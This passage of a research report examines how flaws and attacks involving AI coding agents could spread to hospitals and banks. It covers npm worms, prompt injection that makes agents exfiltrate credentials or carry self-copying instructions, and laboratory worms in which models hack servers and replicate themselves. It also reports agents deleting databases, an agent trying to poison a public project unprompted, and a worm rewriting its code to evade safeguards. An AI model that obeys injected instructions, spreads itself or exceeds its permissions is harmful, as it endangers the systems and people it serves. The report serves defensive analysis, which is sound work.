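Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end. The same trend is milder in AI developers' public code, where *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by about eight percentage points.

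The company that He and colleagues studied was well placed to benefit from AI tools, because it had unlimited access to them and a good deal of recent code. AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories started since 2022. In older ones the increase was 12%, which was not statistically significant. Hospitals and banks run a lot of old software, so the extra output and the strain on reviewers may reach them more slowly.

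### The same flaw in many systems

Programmers at different companies make different mistakes, at least some of the time, but their mistakes may become more alike when many companies use the same model. A model learns typical ways of writing a login page or a payment form, and if one of those ways is insecure, the model may reproduce it for every customer who asks for that feature.

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, measured how often the same feature came with the same security flaw. They had six models write 1,050 programs and ran security scanners over the results. The models scored between 31% and 51% on this measure, and four of the six scored 100% for account registration. Flaws also recurred across unrelated kinds of application, such as online shops and blogs, with scores of 42% to 59%. Rewording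 the request reduced the repetition but did not remove it.

The researchers commissioned these programs as tests. Scanners raise false alarms, but a manual check confirmed 74% to 82% of the findings. There is good laboratory evidence that AI-written code repeats the same flaws, but no published study appears to have counted the same flaw across many companies' live systems, including those of hospitals and banks.

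Buying from a different AI company may not help much. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation programs and found only three flaws that were unique to one model. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) listed the ten most common types of flaw for each of eight models, and the eight lists contained only 11 different types.

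But agents prone to the same types of flaw don't always introduce them in the same tasks. Wu and colleagues found that at least one of their six agents secured 44% of the tasks, while the best single agent secured 25%. A second model checking the first model's work should therefore catch some of what it missed, though none of the six agents secured the remaining 56%.

### Why most mistakes stay local

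An agent's ordinary mistake has a reproduction number of zero, because nothing copies it to another system. The Replit agent wiped one customer's database, Claude Code erased one engineer's website, and Kiro interrupted one AWS service in one region. Each mistake caused real trouble for the system's owner but did not spread.

However, agents do copy flaws within a single company's code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave leading agents 20 programming tasks in real projects, each in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure answers was 35 percentage points lower on average. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. Agents could therefore copy one old weakness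 in the scheduling software into several new features, though it would still be confined to the supplier's code.

A mistake spreads much further when it happens at a provider that many others share, as when the scheduling supplier's faulty update reached 200 hospitals. Two AWS outages show how far such failures can spread, though neither was reported to involve AI agents. In October 2025, a 15-hour outage took many customers' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. An automated program also set off an AWS failure in December 2021 that disrupted Netflix, Disney's parks and robot vacuum cleaners, according to Soper and Gillum (2021) in *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage*. Kiro's deletion was minor mainly because few people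 urgently needed the service it hit. An agent that made the same decision with similar permissions over a service that hospitals or banks relied on could have done far more harm.

The other exception is when an attacker finds the same flaw in several products. Suppose five suppliers of hospital software ask the same model for a password-reset page, and all five pages have the same weakness. Hospitals that chose different suppliers, partly to avoid failing together, could then all be attacked through that weakness. The attacker would still have to adapt the attack to each product, but the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents can do much of that work.

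Such a flaw would also be hard to fix. When a shared package has a flaw, its maintainer can publish one repair and warn everyone who uses it. The five suppliers share a model, not a package, so each would have to find and fix its own copy of the flaw, and a supplier that had never heard of the other four might not know to look.

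## Spread through software packages and stolen credentials

Unlike insecure code, a poisoned package can copy itself from one company to the next if it steals the credentials that programmers use to publish software. Since September 2025, worms known as Shai-Hulud have repeatedly spread this way through npm, the largest public store of JavaScript packages. People wrote and released these worms on purpose, so the attacks are not evidence that AI agents misbehave. But they show how quickly one bad release can spread, and attackers have begun to use coding agents to help spread such releases.

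### How a package becomes a worm

Modern programs often rely on hundreds of packages, most of them written by strangers. A package can run a short set-up script when someone installs it, and in most of these attacks the malicious code ran at that point.

Suppose a programmer at the hospital scheduling supplier installs a small package for drawing calendars, an hour after an attacker hid a worm in it. The package's set-up script searches the laptop for credentials and sends them to the attacker. They include a token for publishing packages, because the programmer maintains three small packages as a hobby. The worm downloads those three packages, adds itself to each and publishes them as routine updates. Anyone who installs one of the updates runs the worm again. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency,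 describes the same steps.

Once released, the worm can spread without further action by the attacker. The November 2025 version copied itself without contacting the attacker's servers and tried to poison up to 100 packages per victim, according to Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025).

Some victims spread the worm much further than others. Postman, which makes tools for testing software, was one of the worst spreaders in November. One of its automated builds downloaded a poisoned package and had access to a token for publishing Postman's packages. According to Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*, the worm poisoned 17 of those packages within fifteen minutes. About fifteen hours later, it reached an engineer's laptop at Trigger.dev, another software company. That laptop held no publishing token, and none of the company's packages were infected.

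The security company Wiz found that two packages, one of them Postman's, caused more than 60% of the infections it could trace. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) concludes that removing a few packages early can greatly reduce an outbreak.

### From September 2025 to October 2026

GitHub, which runs npm, learned of the first wave on 14 September 2025. According to its post *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), it removed the infected packages and blocked new uploads that carried known traces of the worm. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the worm had briefly infected packages from CrowdStrike. Kurmi's list in *ctrl/tinycolor and 40+ NPM Packages Compromised* (2025) also includes three packages whose names begin with "rxnt", apparently from RXNT, an American seller of medical-records software. The attacker collected stolen data through a free web service that shut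 the address down after 100 requests, according to *Shai-Hulud* (2025), a researcher's notes on the attack at ramimac.me.

The November wave started with packages from AsyncAPI, a project that many companies build on. PostHog, which sells website analytics software, had infected packages on npm from 04:11 to 09:30 UTC on 24 November, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*. Postman took about three hours to notice the problem and two more hours to remove 13 of its 17 packages. It could not remove the other four itself because npm's rules prevented it from withdrawing packages that public software relied on. Chehab puts the exposure at about six hours, but the timeline in the same article covers nearly eleven.

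In February 2026, a similar worm called SANDWORM_MODE appeared in packages named almost the same as popular tools, including Claude Code, to catch people who mistyped the tools' names. It stole some data within seconds but usually waited two to four days before trying to spread, according to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026).

CanisterWorm followed on 20 March. A group called TeamPCP had hacked Trivy, a security scanner that companies run in their release pipelines, and used it to steal publishing tokens. *CanisterWorm* (Likhith, 2026) traces how the group then used those tokens to release poisoned packages. *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise* (Eriksen, 2026) lists the first packages affected.

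The Mini Shai-Hulud worm, also TeamPCP's work, was active in April and May. On 19 May the attackers published 639 poisoned package versions in an hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026). That month the group also released the worm's source code. IT Pro's *Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again* reports that the code soon disappeared from GitHub, but that researchers believe others had already copied it.

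More variants appeared over the summer. ChainDrop began on 4 August with the account of a single maintainer, whose packages include the data-storage tool keyv. In October, attackers put malicious code into the repository of Tensorlake, a cloud company, under a maintainer's name, and the project's normal pipeline released it (The Hacker News, *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm*, 2026). Checking the release's origin would not have revealed the attack, because the release did come from Tensorlake's pipeline.

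| Wave | Poisoned packages | Source of the count | Time until removal | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | At least 187 | Krebs on Security | No reliable figure | 36 repositories of stolen data |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | 796 | Datadog | About 5 hours at PostHog, 5 to 11 at Postman | More than 12,000 machines |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | At least 19 | Help Net Security | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
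| CanisterWorm, March 2026 | 47 | Eriksen | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, 19 May 2026 | 323 | TechRadar | No reliable figure | OpenAI confirmed exposure; total unknown |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | 444 | IT Pro | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | 1 | The Hacker News | Apparently within a day | No reliable figure |

The November victims are the easiest to count because that worm posted stolen data in public repositories, where researchers could read it. The figure of 12,000 machines comes from Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*. ChainDrop also posts the data it steals publicly, but encrypts it first, so outsiders cannot see whose it is. The gaps in the table therefore do not mean the later waves were small.

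Some published package counts are much higher, often because they count versions as packages. CISA reports more than 500 packages for the first wave, but it probably counted versions, since SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and over 500 versions. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* appears to count the 1,381 versions that the security company Aikido found across 444 packages.

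The counts also depend on when they were made. Hackread's *19,000 Repos Hit* gives an early count of 425 packages for the November wave. Datadog later counted 796 by merging lists from seven companies. The Daily Perspective's *Self-spreading worm weaponises npm, targets Iran with destructive wiper* (2026) reports more than 140 packages for CanisterWorm, a week after Eriksen listed 47. The worm may have spread further in that time, but Eriksen's list is the better source because it names the packages.

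### What download counts measure

News reports often convey the size of a wave by adding up downloads of the affected packages. The total quoted for Mini Shai-Hulud is 518 million. For ChainDrop, Aikido gives more than two billion downloads a month and Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) gives 1.3 billion. These figures show how popular the packages normally are. They include downloads of clean versions, usually from long before the attack, and many of the downloads come from automated builds that fetch the same package several times a day.

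One of the packages in the May attack normally gets around 10 million downloads a month, or about 14,000 an hour. If its poisoned version had been available for five hours, the package would have had about 70,000 downloads in that time. Many would have been of older versions, because careful projects specify the exact version to install. A single company's build machines might account for hundreds of the rest.

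The packages in the November wave had over 20 million weekly downloads in total, and Wiz counted more than 12,000 infected machines, a rough ratio of one for every 1,700 weekly downloads. The ratio would be different for a wave that lasted longer or hit packages that update automatically.

Download counts can also miss infections. Many companies keep private copies of the packages they use, and some of these stores continued to supply the November worm for weeks after npm removed it. Those downloads would not appear in npm's figures.

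### Coding agents as targets, hiding places and carriers

Coding agents attract thieves because they hold many credentials. In a survey reported in LeadDev's *Shai-Hulud shows engineering teams have a new AI security problem* (2026), 81% of teams let coding agents change their code, and nearly a quarter had agents reuse a person's credentials. SANDWORM_MODE searched for keys to nine AI providers' models, and the Tensorlake worm copied the settings files of five AI coding tools. A month after the November wave, more than 200 stolen keys for AI services still worked, according to Wiz. Google has seen one criminal group sell stolen AI-tool credentials to others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026).

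On its own, a stolen key to an AI model mostly lets a thief run the model at the victim's expense. Stealing an agent's settings files can be more dangerous, because they may list the databases and cloud accounts the agent connects to and contain the tokens for accessing them.

Several 2026 versions of the worms also change a project's settings so that the malware runs again when someone opens the project in Claude Code or in Visual Studio Code, a popular editor. Deleting the poisoned package therefore may not remove the infection. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a June variant, Miasma, that placed itself directly in projects' source code as well as in npm packages. This tactic does not depend on AI, because it works equally well through an ordinary editor.

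Agents can bring malware into a company or take data out of it. The SANDWORM_MODE worm used prompt injection to take data out. It added a fake tool to the victim's AI coding assistant, with hidden instructions to read credential files and gather the credentials for the attacker. *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf among the targets. It is unclear how often assistants followed these instructions, and the worm could also steal credentials without using an assistant.

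The security company Mandiant investigated a more serious case at an unnamed business that provides software over the internet. An attacker took over a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package the attacker had poisoned, and someone apparently accepted the suggestion. The attacker then stole access tokens and spread Shai-Hulud across about 100 of the business's internal code repositories, taking credentials and product source code. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) notes that Mandiant did not say when this happened or how the attacker got into the session.

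The attacker also poisoned one of the company's own packages, and the worm spread to a second employee who installed that package. There is no report of the worm reaching customers.

In July 2025, an attacker added a written instruction to the AI to the public code for the Visual Studio Code extension of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The instruction was to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped it in an official release. Amazon said a syntax error had stopped it from running and that customers' systems were unharmed. The company traced the breach to an access token with broader permissions than necessary.

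People had installed the extension nearly a million times, though far fewer would have had the bad version. The instruction contained nothing to make it spread, so this was an attempted shared-component failure. Its purpose was to destroy things, and in that respect it was closer to a disaster for essential services than the npm worms were.

A person was behind each of these attacks. The worms would have spread without coding agents, as the November one did by stealing publishing tokens from build machines. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, by contrast, the agent tried to poison a public project on its own initiative. So far, coding agents have mainly given attackers more credentials to steal and another way into systems.

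### Why hospitals and banks kept running

After the worm's November wave, Cabra's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* traced stolen data to 1,195 organisations, including 53 in banking and financial services, 26 in insurance and 38 in healthcare. One set of data came from a financial company's build system and contained 18 credentials, at least one of which still worked three days after the attack became public. Cabra works for Entro, which sells products for managing credentials and so has an interest in making the danger look large. Nobody has reported that the worm closed a hospital ward or stopped a bank's payments.

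The main reason is that the worms were built to steal, and stolen credentials are worth more while the victim keeps working and suspects nothing. The November worm did try to delete files, but only if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen. Even then it targeted only the current user's own folder, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that there is no evidence that every infection got that far.

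The malware also did less harm because of where it ran. Wiz found that 99% of the infections began while a machine was installing a package, and that only 23% were on developers' own computers. Most of the others were on machines that build and test software, usually in temporary environments that a company can delete and recreate. A hospital normally receives a supplier's program after it has been built and tested. If the worm had infected the scheduling supplier, it would have stolen the supplier's credentials, but the 200 hospitals' servers would probably have kept running normally.

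Live systems were separate from the infected machines at the companies that have published accounts of their infections. Postman said the worm could not reach customer data because the company had segmented its systems. At Trigger.dev, an intruder used an engineer's stolen GitHub access for 17 hours to copy code, then spent ten minutes vandalising 16 repositories. Staff saw many alerts, cut off the account within four minutes and restored the code within seven hours. Trigger.dev found no sign that the intruder had touched its live databases.

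Quick removal also helped. New infections fell sharply after the first day of the November wave, although the worm kept creating 100 to 200 new repositories of stolen data a day for a month. More than 90% of these late infections came from one poisoned extension for code editors. The extension store had withdrawn it, but installed copies remained because there was no newer version to replace them. When the maintainers published a clean, higher-numbered version on 24 December, the infections almost stopped.

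Many poisoned versions are removed before companies that wait to install updates would have installed them. Kurmi writes that most attacks of this kind are discovered within 24 hours. In July 2026, GitHub's automatic update service began waiting three days before proposing ordinary new versions, but it still proposes security fixes immediately. GitHub (2026) also describes turning off set-up scripts by default in the next version of npm, and an optional second approval before a package is published. The worm infected Postman partly because one of the company's projects lacked the file that fixes exact package versions, so the build automatically installed the poisoned ones.

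A three-day wait would not stop every attack. SANDWORM_MODE delays two to four days before spreading, so it could outlast the wait unless a scanner recognised the code first. But *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026, four packages got past npm's new malware checks while carrying a version of the worm that researchers had already documented.

Luck helped limit the damage. Wiz found that a bug in the November worm apparently stopped it from collecting the contents of companies' cloud password stores, and Hackread reports that the attackers sometimes failed to include the worm's main file in the packages they poisoned. Later attackers can fix such mistakes, especially now that the source code is available.

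Attackers can also choose a destructive payload. CanisterWorm had a destructive component aimed at Iran, according to The Daily Perspective, and SANDWORM_MODE contained a file-wiping routine that was switched off. The Tensorlake worm keeps checking whether a stolen GitHub token still works. If the victim cancels the token, which is normally one of the first things defenders do, the worm runs more code from the attacker, which researchers think is probably destructive. The 2017 NotPetya attack had already shown that a poisoned update can carry a destructive payload.

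The greater danger for hospitals and banks may be what attackers later do with the stolen credentials. Around half of the cloud credentials stolen in November still worked a month later. On 25 December, Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, reported that thieves had taken $7 million from its users through a malicious update to its browser extension. The November worm had stolen credentials for publishing that extension, and the company said with "high confidence" that the incidents were probably related.

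An attacker could use the scheduling supplier's credentials in the same way, weeks after engineers had removed the worm. The malicious code would arrive in the supplier's own update, which the hospitals' servers install overnight, so waiting three days before installing new packages would not protect the hospitals.

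## Spread from machine to machine and from agent to agent

The npm worms spread by stealing publishing tokens each time, so defenders knew which credentials to cancel. Researchers have since built a worm that uses an AI model to work out a separate attack for each machine it reaches. Other researchers have spread written instructions from one AI agent to the next without breaking into any computer. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories, where conditions favoured the attacker.

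### A worm that plans each attack

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it can't infect a machine that lacks the flaws those attacks exploit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could remove that limit.

The worm works much like a coding agent with a hostile goal. On each new machine, the model checks what is running, identifies a possible weakness, writes code to exploit it and tries another approach if the code fails. Once the worm controls the machine, it installs a copy of itself, which searches for more targets. The copies share any passwords they find. The model dates from 2025, is free to download and is small enough to run on a single powerful chip.

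The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness common in real companies, such as outdated software or a default password. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and nobody guided the worm after its release.

On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and installed working copies of itself on 20.4 (61.8%). Chains of infection averaged about five generations and reached seven in two runs. Guan and colleagues report the 61.8% correctly, but their other headline figure, that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, is a slip. The 23.1 machines are 73.8% of the 31.3 weaknesses identified, not of the 33 machines.

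The worm found the right weakness in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of its attempts to exploit one succeeded. In most of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. After a successful break-in, the worm installed a copy of itself 88% of the time, using tools the researchers had built for the purpose. It still spread through most of the network because different copies kept retrying the difficult machines. A worm whose model wrote better code would probably spread faster.

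Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. It used published descriptions of the flaws rather than discovering them itself, but it could exploit flaws that many real organisations would not yet have repaired.

The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. A hospital would have more time to react to such a worm than to one that uses the same ready-made attack on every machine.

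### The computers the worm needs

The AI model in this worm needs a graphics processor (GPU) with far more memory than an ordinary office computer has, so it could not run on a reception computer or a ward printer. Copies of the worm on such machines therefore send their requests to a copy on one with a suitable GPU. If this works, the attacker pays nothing extra for each new infection, and no AI company can stop the outbreak by closing an account.

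The main experiment did not test that part of the design. The network had five machines labelled as GPU machines, but the researchers had only 30 real GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so they pooled them outside the test network and ran the model there. Every copy of the worm sent its queries to this pool through the first infected machine. Disconnecting that machine would presumably have left all the copies in these runs without a model, although Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure.

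The missing step, setting up a model on a captured machine, was tested separately. Given administrator passwords for machines with real GPUs, the worm set up its own working model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). The worm can therefore spread, and it can usually set up its model on a captured machine, but no run showed it doing both for a week on stolen computers alone.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI models to break into a server and install a working AI model there, along with the software it needs to act as an agent. In one trial, a freely available model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy ran on the hacked machine and launched the next attack from there. Some other tests used OpenAI's Codex as the agent software,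 with a freely available model in place of OpenAI's own.

In repeated tests against one server, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it was installing a Qwen model because it had no access to its own files. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%.

These targets were easier than most real ones. Each had a suitable GPU, one simple weakness, login details stored where an intruder could find them, and no defences. The researchers also told the model which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding enough machines that the model can break into and run on.

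Both teams also ordered their models to spread. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which the UK AI Security Institute said it had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted, though models had become much better at the skills needed to do so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face chose their own target but did not copy themselves onto its servers.

### Instructions that copy themselves

Prompt injection can also spread from agent to agent. If a hidden instruction tells an agent to copy it into whatever the agent writes next, any other agent that reads the result may do the same. This can happen even if the agents' computers have no security flaws, because the instruction spreads through the messages that agents normally read and write.

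Researchers first showed in 2024 that an attack could spread from one AI agent to another. Morris II, named after the 1988 worm, spread among AI email assistants. An assistant stored the malicious email with its owner's other emails, drew on it when drafting a later message, and so sent it to someone new. Prompt Infection spread between agents working as a team. Agent Smith used an altered image instead of text and spread through a simulation of up to a million agents.

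These systems were simplified and used models that are now old. Newer models resist prompt injection better, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites tests in which it still worked on models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) moved the experiment to OpenClaw, a free personal agent with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw can run commands, edit files and chat on messaging services, and it reads a set of instruction files whenever it starts. The worm gets an agent to add the attacker's instructions to one of these files. After a restart, the agent carries out the attacker's command, and it passes the instructions to other agents it meets in chat channels.

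The researchers ran 2,250 trials on a private test system, using five models. They counted an infection as complete only if the agent saved the instructions, ran the command and passed the instructions on. Agents did all three in 63% of trials.

| Model | Saved the instructions | Ran the command | Passed them on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
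| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Kimi-K2.5 resisted best, partly because it often refused to run a harmful command it had already saved. But it passed the instructions on more often than it ran the command. Some agents could therefore spread the worm without doing anything their owners would notice.

The worm's success depended as much on the route as on the model. When the instructions came in an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, 82% of trials succeeded, compared with 55% for a direct message and 51% for a web page. Add-ons also carried the worm further, because every agent received an identical file. Agents that retyped the instructions in a message tended to reword them, making them vaguer each time. In chains limited to five hops, or transfers from one agent to the next, the worm averaged 4.8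 hops through add-ons and 3.0 through messages. An add-on marketplace has much the same weakness as npm, though its operator can also stop new infections by removing one file.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to stop the worm. Warnings in the agents' instructions cut the worm's success rate from 65% to 37% on the four models the team tested. Restricting which commands an agent could run prevented the damage but barely slowed the spread. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment whose contents disappear after each session, stopped the worm completely, because the agent could no longer change its permanent files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites this result as evidence that the worm can be stopped.

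OpenClaw already includes the sandbox, but none of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could read had it switched on. Many of those files were templates or backups, and people who publish their settings may not be typical, so the share of agents running with the sandbox on is unknown.

The researchers expect the worm to spread more slowly outside the laboratory, because real chat channels are full of other messages and a person might notice one agent asking another to rewrite its settings. They also projected an outbreak across all 40,000 installations, but that projection depends heavily on how many other agents each one exchanges messages with.

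### Crossing between products and through shared files

Using agents from several makers may not limit such a worm. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested three agent products, which they do not name because the makers are still working on fixes. The worm's instructions spread through chains of three agents, including one chain that crossed from one product to another through a shared chat channel. Nobody had to do anything after the first message, because the agents check for work on a schedule.

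Zha and Wang mark each step as achieved in each product but give no success rate for any of them. They report that two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, complied 100% of the time, but don't say how many trials they ran. Their study shows that crossing between products is possible, but not how often it would happen.

In their most worrying result for coding agents, an agent that could only handle files and send messages got a more powerful agent to run the attacker's commands. The hospital scheduling supplier might have a support assistant that reads hospitals' messages but cannot change the code. If that assistant forwards bug reports to the coding agent, a malicious message could still reach the one agent that can publish an update to 200 hospitals.

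A malicious instruction can spread between agents that never exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies this in personal assistants that work for different people. One assistant reads a report containing a hidden instruction and stores the instruction in its long-term memory. Days later, its user asks for a handover note, and the assistant includes the instruction in it. A colleague's assistant then reads the note and stores the instruction too.

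The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, in settings that included software engineering and healthcare operations. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, the poisoned file infected at least one assistant in 80% of runs. The instruction reached a second hop in 57% of runs, a third in 40% and a fourth in 24%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the instruction reached the fourth hop in 76% of runs. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, it spread to between 60% and 80% of the assistants running Luna.

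Shared files make this kind of outbreak hard to clean up. In one simulation, 22 of the 30 infected assistants got the infecting instruction from a single document, either directly or through later infections that began with it. Wiping an assistant's memory would not have protected it for long, because it could pick up the instruction again from the same document.

But the attack relied on a server run by the attacker. Infected assistants sent each new document to this server, which inserted a fresh copy of the instruction. An organisation could block this by letting its assistants contact only approved addresses, and the instruction would then degrade as the assistants reworded it. The attack was also expensive to develop. The researchers tailored the wording to each model, which took 4,002 automated development jobs for Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. All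 the assistants in each simulation ran the same model, so an office with a mixture of models might be harder to infect.

Evidence about coding agents in particular is mixed. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes one study in which self-spreading ideas passed through teams of coding agents. In another study it describes, on poisoned add-ons for coding agents, a similar cycle through social media posts never got past the first hop. The paper also reports that while OpenAI was training its models against attacks, instructions emerged that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages, but OpenAI found no effect outside simulated tools.

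### How far the laboratory networks resemble real ones

Guan and colleagues' network was unusually easy to infect. Every machine had a weakness, every machine could reach every other, and no antivirus program or security team was trying to stop the worm. In a hospital with good network segmentation, a worm on an office computer might be able to reach only a few dozen machines, most of them without a flaw the model could exploit. It would spend much of its time on failed attacks, and each one would give the hospital's staff a chance to notice it.

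The researchers acknowledge all this and call their unsegmented network a worst case. They argue that these are limits of their prototype, and that the basic combination of planning, copying and stolen computing power would still work. They left out features that would hide the worm, and the small model it used was already well behind the best available. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a worm is impossible, but they did not measure how many machines it would reach in a defended network.

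Their worm also occasionally rewrote its own code to get past security controls on the machines it had entered. The researchers had expected that a worm with full control of a machine could disable any safeguard there, so they contained it from outside the virtual machines. A hospital would likewise need to block the worm's traffic with network equipment the worm does not control.

Real defences do not always stop AI agents. Hugging Face had working monitoring, but OpenAI's agents still moved through its servers. Those agents, however, used far stronger models than the laboratory worm did.

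### AI agents against 1,200 real websites

A criminal campaign in autumn 2026 gives some idea of how well AI agents can attack ordinary companies. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, an October Reuters story carried by iTnews, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Between 25 September and mid-October, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long.

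Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered the campaign because the hacker had left the control software, an open-source tool called Cairn, exposed on the internet. Fagerland could watch the agents at work. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. In one case the agents found no way into a large company's main application, so they searched public records for its other systems and got in through a control panel they found that way.

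Fagerland estimated the cost at about $5,000, or $50 for each successful break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that this figure is unconfirmed. The hacker seems to have used a DeepSeek model and Claude Code, though it is hard to be sure. The hacker apparently wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems to steal money later.

The damage may have been modest. Farm equipment maker Deere told Reuters it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. Home appliance maker SharkNinja said the agents had entered a separate site that held only product support pages. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a site run by one of its suppliers. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Cairn's author wrote on social media that the tool was not designed for hacking.

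The hacker's agents broke into roughly one site in twelve, while the laboratory worm took control of 70% of the machines on its network. The comparison is rough, because the worm started inside the network and had a week to keep retrying, while the agents attacked from the internet and could move on to another shop. Still, one in twelve is probably a better guide to what happens when nobody has planted a weakness in every target.

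The hacker in this campaign directed the agents at the sites, and neither report describes agents using one company's server to attack the next, so the campaign was not contagion. The number of victims grew only while the hacker kept paying for more attempts.

Cheap break-ins weaken one argument for expecting AI worms soon. Guan and colleagues stress that a worm running on stolen computers costs its owner nothing per victim, but a criminal who can already break into a company for $50 has little reason to build a worm to save money. A worm would be more useful for reaching machines that are not exposed to the internet, and for continuing an attack after an AI company has closed the attacker's account. Those advantages matter more against a hospital than against an online shop, because many of the machines a ward depends on are deep inside the hospital's network.

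## The mathematics of how far and how fast infection spreads

Whether a worm dies out or fills a network depends mostly on whether it infects machines faster than people clean them. Epidemiologists have long used simple equations to describe how disease spreads in the same way, and in 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted those methods to computer viruses. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) recounts that they treated computers as points in a random network whose links could be one-way. *Internet Quarantine* (2003), by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, summarises their finding that limited defences work as long as the infection rate stays below a critical value.

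### The simplest model

The simplest model ignores the network's links and assumes any machine can infect any other equally easily. Suppose a worm is spreading among the scheduling servers of the 200 hospitals. Each infected server infects another about every two days until staff find and clean it, which takes four days on average.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | All vulnerable machines | 200 |
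| S | Vulnerable machines without the worm | 199 at the start |
| I | Infected machines | 1 at the start |
| β (beta) | Infection rate: new infections per infected machine per day, while nearly all the others are free of the worm | 0.5 |
| γ (gamma) | Removal rate: the share of infected machines that staff clean per day | 0.25 |
| R | Reproduction number, β/γ | 2 |

Each infected server makes β attempts a day, but attempts on servers that already have the worm achieve nothing. Only the fraction S/N succeed, so there are βIS/N new infections a day. Staff meanwhile clean γI servers a day. The daily change in the number infected, dI/dt, is the difference:

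dI/dt = βIS/N − γI

At the start nearly every server is free of the worm, so S/N is close to one and the equation shortens to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The outbreak grows if β is larger than γ, that is, if R is above one. Here R is 0.5/0.25 = 2, because an infected server spends four days infecting one other every two days. The number infected doubles every 0.693/(β − γ) days, or about 2.8 days. If staff cleaned servers in less than two days, R would fall below one and the outbreak would die out, though it might infect a few hospitals first. With R at 0.8, an outbreak that begins on one server reaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 servers on average.

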